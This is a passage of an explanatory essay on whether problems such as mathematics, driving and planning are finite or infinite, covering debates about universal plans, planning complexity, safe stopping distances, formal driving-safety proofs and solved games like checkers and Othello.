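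Zhu and Van Roy then compare three strategies. In each, the agent may guess the switches' values from its experience so far and act on that guess. An agent that considers every switch at once does terribly, because it guesses that one in six of the untested switches is good and loses an average of 1 on each of these. An agent that only considers the first *M* switches can't get beyond *M* bits. But an agent that starts with a few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule keeps improving, and no strategy can beat it by more than a constant factor.

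The successful strategy is a short, fixed set of instructions, so the row of switches is infinite under the novelty definition but finite under the protocol definition. The two definitions therefore can't be versions of the same idea. It helps that the switches are all alike. TAG, another commenter on Kaarel's notes, points out that an infinite collection of one kind of thing can be fairly easy to deal with.

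### Collecting pieces with weights

Kaarel also pictures working on a problem as collecting pieces, each weighted by how much it matters. Nobody can collect infinitely many pieces in a finite time. The problem is infinite if the weights add up to infinity.

Suppose a problem has infinitely many pieces and each weighs 1. Collecting a million of them still leaves an infinite weight to collect, so it completes no measurable fraction of the total. Now suppose the pieces weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first *n* pieces weigh 1 − 1/2ⁿ in total, so after seven pieces, the infinitely many that remain make up less than 1% of the total weight. Kaarel explicitly says that a problem of this second kind doesn't count as infinite.

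This fits the definition based on the amount left if we measure the amount by weight. A diligent collector eventually has more than half of a finite total, and from then on less remains than has been collected. If the total is infinite, more always remains than has been collected.

As with the rowboat's obstacles, shrinking weights don't guarantee a finite total. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. Kaarel allows challenges to be merged in the same way, and says that an infinite problem is then one with infinitely many challenges of at least some constant importance. Progress on such a problem can still be very slow. The series takes about 12,000 terms to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20.

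The weights also depend on what someone wants. Kaarel accepts that mathematics may look finite to a person who only wants a proof of one theorem. Ishual's comment describes a game with an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the one before. The first is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The total novelty is infinite, but the points add up to 1, so a player who solves the first ten puzzles earns 99.9% of the points. Getting a good score is therefore a finite problem, even though solving all the puzzles is an infinite one.

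For mathematics, Kaarel measures progress by mathematicians' intuitions about what is significant, and leaves a better measure for later. One possibility is to let the weight given to each question change as people understand more. A problem could then look mostly unsolved at every stage because each advance makes new questions important. Kaarel's weaker fallback claim, which would make little difference in practice, is that some problems are "practically infinite", meaning that more significant work would remain than anyone could ever finish in this universe.

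### Whether mathematics, thinking and technology go together

Kaarel argues that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all infinite or all finite. The argument has four steps.

1. If mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do it. Mathematicians get further by acquiring tools, such as the idea of a vector space, and an endless supply of mathematics would call for an endless supply of tools.
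2. If the question of how to do mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to think, because mathematicians don't use some profoundly different kind of thinking.
3. If the question of how to think is infinite, so is technology. Words, concepts and methods are technologies for thinking, and so they are part of technology as a whole.
4. If technology is infinite, so is mathematics, because inventions are much like mathematical objects and mathematical ideas do important work throughout technology.

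Because the steps form a circle, they can't show whether all three are infinite or all three are finite. To settle this, Kaarel needs the premise that mathematics is infinite, but admits to being "far from content" with the justification for it. The main support is that mathematicians can see much more of significance ahead than behind, as they could in 1900. This is good evidence that mathematics is nowhere near its end, but it can't show that there is no end, just as the first hundred terms of a series can't show whether its sum is finite.

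Even if the premise is granted, whether the first step is true depends on what "infinite" means. If it means that no protocol is satisfactory, the step is true by definition, as Kaarel notes. If it means that more always remains to be done, the step is false, because pressing the button never ends, yet it is easy to work out how to do it. The mathematicians' sense of how much lies ahead supports the premise in the second sense, but the argument requires the first.

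The second and third steps both draw a conclusion about a whole from one of its parts, which isn't always valid. Kaarel gives the counterexample of a task that combines noughts and crosses with mathematics, each given half the importance. The task contains all of mathematics, but someone who learns noughts and crosses is halfway through it. To exclude such cases, Kaarel requires the link between part and whole to be "faithful", and suggests several meanings for the word without settling on one.

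The fourth step seems the weakest. Kaarel's first reason for it is that "the vibes are very similar, in the relevant way". Mathematical ideas do turn up all over technology, but a finite stock of them might be enough for endless inventions, much as 26 letters are enough for every English novel. The step holds only if inventors will always need new mathematics.

Kaarel typically gives each claim in the notes a probability of at least 85%. If each of the four steps independently had an 85% chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be about 52%. Kaarel thinks the claims are strongly correlated, which would make that chance higher.

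Kaarel applies this distinction to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want. In Kaarel's view, the large problem is to make things go well as minds keep getting better at thinking, and it has no end because new ways of thinking will keep bringing dangers that nobody could have prepared for. People can solve some smaller alignment problems, such as ending the present period of high risk from AI. Kaarel therefore doubts any plan for AI systems to solve alignment once and for all, but still wants people to work on it ambitiously.

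### A short algorithm with no end of things to learn

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes made the main objection in a comment on Kaarel's notes. Byrnes accepts that there are endless mathematical concepts to learn, strategies for thinking about them, and strategies for choosing between those strategies. But he thinks one short learning algorithm can find them all, and that human genes build such an algorithm into the brain. This is a version of what *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* calls the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which goes back to the discovery that the brain's cortex has a simple, uniform structure. The opposing view is that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes.

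Byrnes grants that there may be no single best algorithm. A learner that has twice seen A, then B, then C has to decide whether to expect C the next time it sees A and B, and the right choice depends on how regular its surroundings are. He thinks this matters little because many settings would work. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Nobody found its ideal settings, which might have reduced the practice games it needed from 40 million to 20 million, but it still played far better than any human.

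AlphaZero shows that a short algorithm can discover a great deal, but only in a closed world, since its programmers gave it the rules of each game. TAG similarly objects that superhuman skill in some areas doesn't prove competence in all of them. A learner also can't confirm a hypothesis it can't form. A chimpanzee shown all the evidence for general relativity would not come up with the theory. TAG adds that nobody has written down the algorithm that Byrnes believes the brain contains.

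Kaarel first replies to Byrnes that a satisfactory protocol has to be reasonably fast. A program that tries every string of symbols, in order of length, will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem. This is a finite protocol for a large part of mathematics, but it is too slow to be useful. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and many proofs are much longer than that.

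Kaarel also doubts that the algorithm in a newborn's brain explains what the adult does. People acquire languages, concepts and methods, and then use these to do much of their learning. On this view, offering the newborn's algorithm as an explanation of human learning is rather like explaining stars and living things by stating the laws of physics and telling us to let a universe run.

Kaarel's more general answer to this kind of objection is that anything that got very far in mathematics would keep reprogramming itself, and so wouldn't be a fixed protocol. Kaarel gives this answer in the notes, in response to the argument that a finite protocol for mathematics seems to exist because the present state of the universe may well have a finite description, and people in that universe will go on doing mathematics.

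### Whether that answer empties the claim

The claim risks being unfalsifiable. Any system that succeeds can be said to have reprogrammed itself, and so not to have been following a protocol, while failure is simply taken to show that the protocol was unsatisfactory. Kaarel concedes that "fixed protocol" needs a more precise definition.

A theorem about learning agents suggests how hard it will be to separate finite problems from infinite ones. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) treats an agent as a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. It proves that we can describe any agent as switching between the members of some set of other agents, and that there are infinitely many such sets. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees follows one fixed rule, but we can also describe it as switching between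 "always heat" and "never heat". Under the second description, it never settles on either as long as the temperature keeps crossing 18 degrees, so whether an agent is fixed or forever changing depends on which description we choose.

In practice, the difference is also a matter of degree. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current AI systems, including language models with added memory, on a continuum from static models to agents that keep changing themselves.

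The claim is defensible if it is about methods. Someone could list the methods available at the start, such as every proof technique in today's textbooks, and claim that no system will get far in mathematics with those alone. This could turn out to be false, so it isn't empty. But Byrnes already agrees with it. He disputes the further claim that no finite program can produce new methods as they become necessary. Kaarel's answer doesn't support that further claim, because a program that rewrites itself is still a finite program when it starts. The endless row of switches is a small case in which a short rule has been proven to be enough, though only for switches that are all alike.

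Kaarel's more plausible claim is that people can know such a program's code without understanding what it will become. This matters to anyone who has to approve a machine beforehand, because a machine may respond well to every situation even if nobody can predict how it will respond.

Another argument for endless learning doesn't need mathematics to be infinite. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the fact that an agent is part of its world and so has less capacity than the world. The agent may be unable to store the best fixed solution, and may do better to keep adjusting an approximate one to its latest experience. This could be true even in a finite world, as long as the world is much bigger than the agent. But the agent may still be able to store an adequate solution.

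### Which definition driving meets

Like the button, driving is infinite only in the amount left to do, since there is always another trip to make.

Driving looks at least practically infinite if we judge it by novelty. Drivers will keep meeting odd things like Ed Olson's man with a disco ball and Phil Koopman's dog on an invisible leash, and people keep inventing new vehicles and new ways to misuse them. But we can't use Zhu and Van Roy's definition as it stands to determine whether better driving requires new information at a steady rate, because the definition covers only settings in which an action doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next.

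The answer changes if we weigh each kind of event by how likely it is to occur. Suppose a trip brings a thousand events on average, counting everything from a red light to a flood. The probabilities of meeting each kind of event on that trip then add up to at most a thousand, even if there are infinitely many kinds. Because the total is finite, the engineers can get as close to it as they like by dealing with a finite number of kinds, starting with the most likely. Infinitely many kinds may remain, but their probabilities will add up to very little, like the later terms of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … . The same is true of expected harm if there is a limit to the harm that one event can do. By this measure, driving on roads that never change is a finite problem, as long as each kind of event has some adequate response.

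The number of kinds of events that engineers need to handle may still be too large for any company, and researchers have to measure how fast the remaining risk shrinks. Roads also change. A kind of event that was once too rare to matter can become common, as encounters with electric scooters did in many cities, which leaves engineers with more to do than the year before.

Judged by protocol, whether driving is finite depends on the standard it has to meet. Probably no fixed set of instructions could respond well to everything that may ever happen on a road. Matching a competent human driver, as the United Nations rules require, is a much more limited goal, and a protocol that achieved it would make driving finite in Kaarel's sense. But it isn't obvious where a robotaxi's protocol ends. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning after deployment, describes the usual practice, in which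 a system learns a policy and then stops learning when it goes into use. Waymo's cars may work like that between updates, but its engineers keep learning, and the company changed its weather controls and maps within a day of the San Antonio flood.

Abel and colleagues would ask whether the best drivers ever stop learning. They probably don't if the roads keep changing, but a driver who has stopped learning may be good enough for many years. The direct test would be to freeze a self-driving car's software and see how its driving record changes as the roads change.

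## Counting plans, and rules that cover endless cases

A car whose software never changes must start with a response to every possible sensor reading. In the late 1980s, robotics researchers argued about how much storage a complete set of responses would take. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers had proposed giving robots a *universal plan*, a table or function that gives an immediate action for every possible situation.

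An ordinary plan is a sequence of steps from one starting point to one goal, and it stops working as soon as something interrupts the sequence. A robot with a universal plan looks at the world, finds the plan's entry for what it sees, acts, and looks again. In Schoppers's example, a robot builds with toy blocks while a baby knocks them down. The robot doesn't have to predict what the baby will do, because the plan has an entry for wherever the blocks end up.

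### Ginsberg's proof

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford University proved that most universal plans are too big to build. He assumed the planner had unlimited time to work out the right actions beforehand, and considered only the hardware needed to store them.

1. The robot has *n* sensors that each read yes or no. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations.
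2. The robot has *a* actuators, such as motors, which are each on or off. That makes 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation, and (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans.
3. An engineer stores a plan as a circuit of *g* gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, because a gate can answer yes or no to each of the four combinations of inputs.
4. The engineer connects both inputs of every gate, and every actuator, to a gate or a sensor. That makes 2*g* + *a* connections with *g* + *n* choices for each, so there are at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits.
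5. Each circuit carries out only one plan. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

The table shows roughly how many gates it takes before there are as many circuits as plans when there is only one actuator. The last row is for the road junction with fifty yes-or-no features.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 31,000 |
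| 30 | about 1 billion | 20 million |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 12 trillion |

These figures describe typical cases, not worst cases. With ten sensors, circuits of 60 gates can carry out fewer than one in five trillion of the possible plans. Approximate actions don't help much, because a robot that may move 1.5 inches instead of 1.6 still has to decide whether to move at all, and the table covers only that decision.

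Ginsberg's proof is about a very large but finite number of situations. It doesn't cover situations nobody has thought of, because he assumes the sensors always give the robot enough information to choose the right action. Even with that generous assumption, the robot usually can't store the plan.

### What structure saves

The proof applies to an arbitrary plan, in which the response to one situation can be unrelated to the response to the next. Useful plans are rarely like that. Suppose each of fifty sensors detects whether an object is in one patch of road, and the car should brake if any sensor detects one. A circuit for this plan needs 49 gates instead of 12 trillion.

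David Chapman makes this objection in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He points out that Ginsberg's arithmetic would also prove that vision is impossible, since a picture has a great many pixels. But many combinations of readings never occur, and a machine can, with little computation, sort the rest into groups that call for the same response.

Ginsberg had offered a hard case: stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which means allowing for more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements. Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program he wrote in one day that copies any stack of blocks it is given as a model. He ran it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in every one of them. A circuit of 152 gates decides what the program does, while an arbitrary plan for that many situations would need more than 10⁵³ gates.

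Blockhead needs so little because it ignores nearly everything. It has a few markers that it can place on points in the image. To fetch an "e", it puts one marker on a block with that letter and moves another up to the top of the pile. If anything is on top of the "e", it puts the top block on the table and looks again. It never records which blocks it is clearing away.

The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds the "e" and reads the layout directly from the program's data instead of from a picture. Ginsberg had already complained about similar help in Nils Nilsson's universal plan for the fruitcake problem, which used sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Chapman defends Blockhead's visual operations by arguing that almost all of them are general ones that human vision seems to have too. The markers also give Blockhead a memory,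 so it can respond differently to the same readings, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense can't do. Despite these differences, Blockhead shows that we can learn little about the plan for a particular task from the average plan.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, reaches a similar conclusion without a separate visual system. He rejects the assumption that sensors are independent, and calculates that the size of even an average plan for *w* situations grows only as *w*/log *w*. His own plans for *N* blocks grow far more slowly, as *N*³, while the number of situations grows roughly as *N*^*N*. For ten blocks, *N*³ is a thousand and *N*^*N* is ten billion. His plans stay small because they use variables, so the single instruction "if something is on the block you want, move it" replaces a separate entry for every pair of blocks.

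Other tasks may lack this kind of structure. Ginsberg's example is chess, where moving one piece by one square can completely change the best reply. For some simpler games, however, exhaustive search has produced complete tables.

### Whose baby is it?

Ginsberg also uses Schoppers's own example against him. He imagines putting down the first block and going to get the second, only for the baby to move the first. He puts it back, and the baby moves it again. A universal plan would keep putting the block back for as long as the baby kept moving it. Ginsberg says he would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on where the baby was and whose baby it was, since he can discipline his own more effectively.

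Ginsberg uses this to argue that the right action depends on many facts in subtle ways, so the plan won't compress. It also shows a problem unrelated to size, which is that the table covers only combinations of things the designer listed, even if it can be compressed. A designer who lists the positions of the blocks has no entry for who the baby's parents are, and may have no action for locking a door. Schoppers promised reactions only for "anticipated situations", so his plan is universal only over what its designer anticipated.

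Schoppers and Ginsberg disagreed less than their argument suggests. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as stores of ready answers that use more memory to save time. Schoppers thinks either extreme is a mistake, and argues only for using more memory than Ginsberg would like. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action in every situation from stores that do so only in some. Ginsberg's original article had conceded that a designer may be able to prepare for all reasonably likely events, and perhaps even for "the vaguely likely ones". He insisted only that a robot must then be able to think again when something less likely happens, or there will be permanent limits on what it can do.

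### Thinking on the spot is hard too

A program that works out what to do is also a collection of logic gates, so Ginsberg had to explain why his proof didn't rule out planning altogether. He argued, admittedly from intuition, that people can work out what to do, so a machine probably could too, as long as the world behaves predictably. Chapman replied that a predictable world would help a store of ready-made reactions just as much.

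Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes the comparison more exact. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, considers a closed world described by a finite list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. A program can always determine whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal, since *n* facts allow only 2ⁿ states.

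Bylander proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. A program can save memory by splitting the problem in half. To find out whether the robot can get from A to B in 1,000 steps, it tries each state in turn as a halfway point, and checks whether the robot can get from A to that state in 500 steps and from there to B in another 500. It splits each half in the same way until it is down to single steps. With 50 facts there are about 50 levels of halving, and the program has to remember only a few states at each, so a few thousand bits of memory are enough, though the search could take longer than anyone can wait.

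The problem is this hard because a planning problem can encode any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

Bylander's result is about planning problems in general, and particular kinds may be easy. A robot can solve any ordinary block-stacking problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up, moving no block more than twice. Finding the shortest solution is hard, but a complete plan needs only adequate responses.

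Planning gets harder when the list of objects has no end. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) compares languages for describing planning problems. If a language has finitely many names for objects and no way to build new ones, a program can always determine whether a plan exists. If the language has function symbols, it can name endlessly many objects, such as a box, the lid of the box, the lid of the lid, and so on. Planning is then undecidable in general, which means that no program can correctly determine whether a plan exists for every problem. A program that tries all possible plans in order of length will find a plan if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none. Planning remains undecidable even if no action has more than one precondition and no action makes a fact false.

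This proves that no finite method settles every case, but it doesn't establish whether a car will meet the unsolvable ones. A language that can describe unsolvable problems can also describe easy ones, such as crossing an empty street. A driver also rarely has to know that no plan exists, because pausing to think or simply stopping the car is often good enough.

### Small, fast or complete

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, thought neither Ginsberg nor Schoppers had settled the matter rigorously. They call a universal plan complete if it eventually reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They also want its size and running time to grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

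It is easy to meet either limit alone. A gigantic table can be fast, because the robot finds its entry by checking one fact at a time, so 50 facts take only 50 checks. A planning program can be small if it works out the next step afresh every time, but it may then take a very long time. It also has to look for the shortest plan, because otherwise it may turn a switch on, replan, turn it off, and repeat this forever.

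No plan can meet both limits for every problem, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. To prove this, Jonsson and Bäckström turn logic puzzles into planning problems. The robot sets each of *n* variables to true or false, and can reach the goal only if its choices satisfy every condition in the puzzle. A small, fast and complete plan would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that this would make the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, collapse to its second level. Most theorists doubt that it collapses. The result holds however someone compresses the plan, so it also covers plans that use Schoppers's variables.

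Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading their result too negatively, because many particular kinds of problem have small, fast universal plans. Robots can also get by with planning only a few moves ahead. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap robot with a laser scanner and no precomputed data. When something blocks its way, it considers sequences of up to four moves and prefers the shortest safe one. A robot with simple reflexes deals with one obstacle at a time, so it may get trapped in a corner, turning away from one wall only to face the other. In the tests, planning several moves ahead worked better than reflexes.

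Speed is still a problem for run-time planning. Chandler and colleagues describe an earlier system for a simulated car that took about three seconds to return a safe path. Checking the path took about 20 milliseconds, and preparing the model and passing messages took the rest. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) covers 45 metres in three seconds.

### One rule for infinitely many cases

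The argument that open worlds defeat planning depends on the premise that each plan handles only finitely many obstacles. Loops refute that premise. In an example from *Learning a Plan in the Limit* (Caldon and Martin, 2007), a robot gets a bag with an unknown number of blocks and has to sort them all into at least two piles of at least two blocks each. A plan that branches on the number of blocks can cover any finite set of bags, but not every possible bag. With a loop, the robot can put blocks on two piles in turn until the bag is empty. This works for every bag with four or more blocks, so one plan covers infinitely many cases.

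Caldon and Martin are more interested in how a robot could learn such a plan from examples. Their robot's first plan is to put one block on each of four piles and repeat this until the bag is empty. This works for bags of 20 and 40 blocks but fails for a bag of 15, because the robot runs out partway through a round. The robot switches to five piles, which works for all three bags and for any other bag holding a multiple of five blocks, from ten upwards, but would fail if the next bag held 12. In the problems they study, the robot may settle on a correct plan after finitely many mistakes without ever being able to know that the plan is correct. Engineers whose rule has worked on every road so far are in much the same position.

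Timperi, LaValle and LaValle (2024), in *Universal Plans*, go further and do without sensors. They use "universal plan" to mean a single infinite sequence of moves that a robot follows blindly, rather than a table like Schoppers's. Their robot can move left, right, up or down in a maze on a finite grid, and it stays where it is if it bumps into a wall. They prove that one sequence will take it from any starting point to the goal in every finite maze whose cells are connected.

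The sequence only has to contain every finite run of moves somewhere. For any maze, there is a finite run that visits every cell, wherever the robot starts. The infinite sequence contains that run, so the robot reaches the goal by the time it finishes the run. A simple program can generate such a sequence by writing out the whole numbers in order in base 4, with the four digits standing for the four moves.

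So a few lines of code can solve infinitely many mazes that nobody has ever seen. But Timperi and colleagues can't say in advance how long a maze will take. In a sequence where all runs of the same length are equally common, a particular run of 20 moves appears about once every trillion moves. The method also relies on bumps being harmless, which is reasonable for a robot in a padded maze but not for a car.

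### Stopping within the clear distance

Drivers have a more practical rule of the same kind, which is to drive no faster than you can stop within the distance you can see to be clear. If a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b*, it stops after a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres of clear road. If fog reduces the clear distance to 10 metres, the same calculation gives a top safe speed of about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h.

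The formula applies to any obstacle, whether it is a cow, a sofa or a machine that nobody has invented yet, as long as the obstacle isn't moving towards the car and the car can detect that the space is not clear. The rule therefore covers infinitely many distances and obstacles, and an engineer who relies on it doesn't need a list of obstacles. This is the strongest objection to the claim that finite plans must leave gaps in an open world.

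But the rule prevents only one kind of failure. A parked car satisfies it, so the rule limits what a car may do but isn't a complete plan for driving. It also fails to prevent harm in some situations.

Something may enter the clear space. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 of those metres before it brakes and is still moving at about 14 m/s when it reaches the child. Engineers can have the car slow down wherever someone might be hidden, but they have to decide where that is, and on a street lined with parked vans it could be everywhere.

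The car may also fail to recognise a hazard. A thin leash or a sheet of ice can look like clear road. Ice also invalidates the figure for braking. If the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 120 metres instead of 26.25 to stop from 15 m/s.

Finally, stopping can be harmful, as it is on a railway crossing, in rising water or in the path of an ambulance, and driverless fleets have had trouble of this sort. An exception for railway crossings is easy to add, but it starts a new list of places where the car shouldn't stop.

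### Proofs with conditions attached

Engineers have turned rules like this into formal safety models for vehicles. A well-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It sets minimum distances to other vehicles and requires extra care where the view is limited. It also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if the car can do so without causing another. Mobileye aimed to prove that a car that follows the rules never causes a collision, though another driver may still hit it.

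The proofs assume limits on what other road users can do. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the one in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It needs at least 15²/16, or about 14 metres, to stop. The car behind, with the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, needs 26.25 metres, so a gap of about 12.2 metres is enough. (Mobileye's full formula also allows for the car behind speeding up before it reacts.) This holds however many cars there are and whatever their drivers intend. But if the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops dead, it slows faster than the proof assumes, and 12.2 metres is too short.

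Some machine-learning researchers object that safety in an open world cannot be proved at all. Traditional safety engineering starts from known failure rates for parts such as brakes, but a driverless car also depends on perception. It can be suitably cautious only if it can detect when it cannot interpret a scene. This requires an internal representation of the world that separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and nobody can guarantee that for things that both the designers and the training data missed. The car must also predict how toddlers, kangaroos and riders of electric devices not yet on the market will move.

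Defenders of proofs mostly accept this, but say their claim is narrower. A programmer can prove that software is free of certain security flaws, even though a thief may still talk an employee into revealing the password. Engineers can prove that a car won't cause a crash if its sensors, its brakes and the people around it behave within stated limits. Such a proof is useful because engineers learn from it exactly which limits to test. They make progress by finding proofs that need weaker assumptions.

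The two positions are compatible, and the conditional one seems right about what a proof can offer. But it brings back McCarthy's difficulty with the rowboat, because an engineer who attaches conditions to a proof, such as a dry road and a clean sensor lens, can never be sure the list is complete.

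## Finite problems that have been solved completely

Nobody can finish listing the conditions that a proof about a car depends on, but in a board game the conditions are the rules, which are already written down. People can therefore plan some games through to the end. The method is easiest to see in a game small enough to work through by hand.

### Twenty-one stones

Two players start with a pile of 21 stones. They take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. *Backward induction* solves the game by working back from the end.

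With 0 stones left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With 1, 2 or 3, the player to move takes them all and wins. With 4, the player has to leave 3, 2 or 1, and the opponent wins from any of these, so 4 is a losing position. From 5, 6 or 7, the player can leave the opponent with 4, so these are winning positions. From 8, every move leaves 7, 6 or 5, so 8 is a losing position. The pattern repeats up to 21.

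| Stones left | Player to move | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | loses | nothing helps against good play |
| 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 | wins | take 1 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | wins | take 2 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 | wins | take 3 |

This table is a complete plan. The first player takes one stone to leave 20, then answers every move of *k* stones by taking 4 − *k*, which leaves 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally 0.

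The same procedure works for any two-player game that always ends, has no chance or hidden information, and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it as a formula. If *p* is a finished position, its value *V*(*p*) is the result. Otherwise

*V*(*p*) = the largest value of −*V*(*q*) among the positions *q* that the player can move to.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, then *V*(4) is the largest of −*V*(3), −*V*(2) and −*V*(1). All three are −1, so *V*(4) = −1.

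The 21-stone game can be played in 223,317 ways but has only 22 positions to label. The table of labels also reduces to one rule, "leave a multiple of four", which works for a pile of any size.

### What "solved" means

A game is *strongly solved* if people know the result and the best move in every position that legal play can reach. The stones table is a strong solution. A game is *weakly solved* if they know the result from the starting position and a strategy that guarantees that result against any replies. A weak solution for the first player can leave out the positions with 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 stones, because a player who follows it never has to move from them.

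A weak solution is a complete plan if "adequate" means getting at least the result that perfect play would give. If perfect play leads to a draw and the opponent blunders, though, a weak solution may miss the win and only draw. Takizawa proposes a level between weak and strong solutions, at which the program also has the best reply to any mistake by the opponent. For Connect Four, this needs about 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong solution.

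A proof can also show which player can win a game without showing how. In Hex, two players place stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides, and exactly one of them always succeeds. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but nobody knows what it is on large boards.

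### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, so working backward through all of them would take far too long. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) searched both forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

The researchers' programs worked backward from the end of the game, finding the value of every checkers position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, 39 trillion positions in all. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in this database. Checkers players have to capture when they can, so games get down to ten pieces quickly. The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions. Including those in the database, the researchers examined only about one in every 3.6 million possible positions.

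Researchers can solve a game without searching every position because a plan needs only one move for its own side in each position, though it must allow for every reply. Suppose each player always has ten moves to choose from. A game of six moves, three by each player, can then be played in a million ways, but a plan for one player has to cover only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 of them. To prove that the game is a draw, researchers need one such plan for each side, or about 2,000 lines of play. In the best case, the number of lines in a proof is roughly the square root of the number in a full search.

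Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The researchers started work on the problem in 1989, stopped in 1996 when it was still too hard, and resumed in 2001. By then, a computation that had taken seven years took a month. They checked their results repeatedly for software bugs and copying errors, and think any remaining mistake would be very unlikely to change the result.

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used forward search alone. He listed the nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, estimated the result of each with a strong Othello program, and chose 2,587 that would together prove a draw if their estimates were correct. To confirm those estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. At the speed he reports, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300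 years. The estimates were correct, so Othello is also a draw.

Both solutions are complete plans, but they store only part of the game and compute the rest during play. The stored part of the checkers proof has only about ten million positions, and when a game runs past them, a program takes around two minutes to work out the link to the endgame database. Takizawa's program looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty, then calculates them.

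### Cubes, chess endings and poker

A Rubik's cube is a puzzle with no opponent and about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that no position needs more than 20 moves to solve, counting any turn of one face as a move. They divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets, then used symmetries and overlaps to reduce the number of sets they had to process to 56 million. Their program found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position in each of these sets. The computation took about 35 years of processor time, which Google donated. Some positions need 20 moves, so the limit can't be lowered.

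The Rubik's Cube has been solved completely without finding the shortest solution for each position, because much longer solutions are enough for most purposes. A beginner's leaflet from the 1980s is a complete plan for all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, though following it may take over a hundred moves.

Chess players have complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, kings included, as long as neither side can still castle. There are about 420 trillion such positions. A program can't label them in order as we did with the stones, because a position can recur. So it starts by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one, and as lost if there are legal moves and they all lead to won ones. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

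In 2012, Moscow State University's Lomonosov supercomputer finished a set of seven-piece chess endgame tables, which filled about 140 terabytes. In one position, the winning side needs 549 moves. Under the usual rules, however, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the losing side could claim a draw in a real game. The tables were computed without this rule, and a complete plan holds only for the exact rules it assumes.

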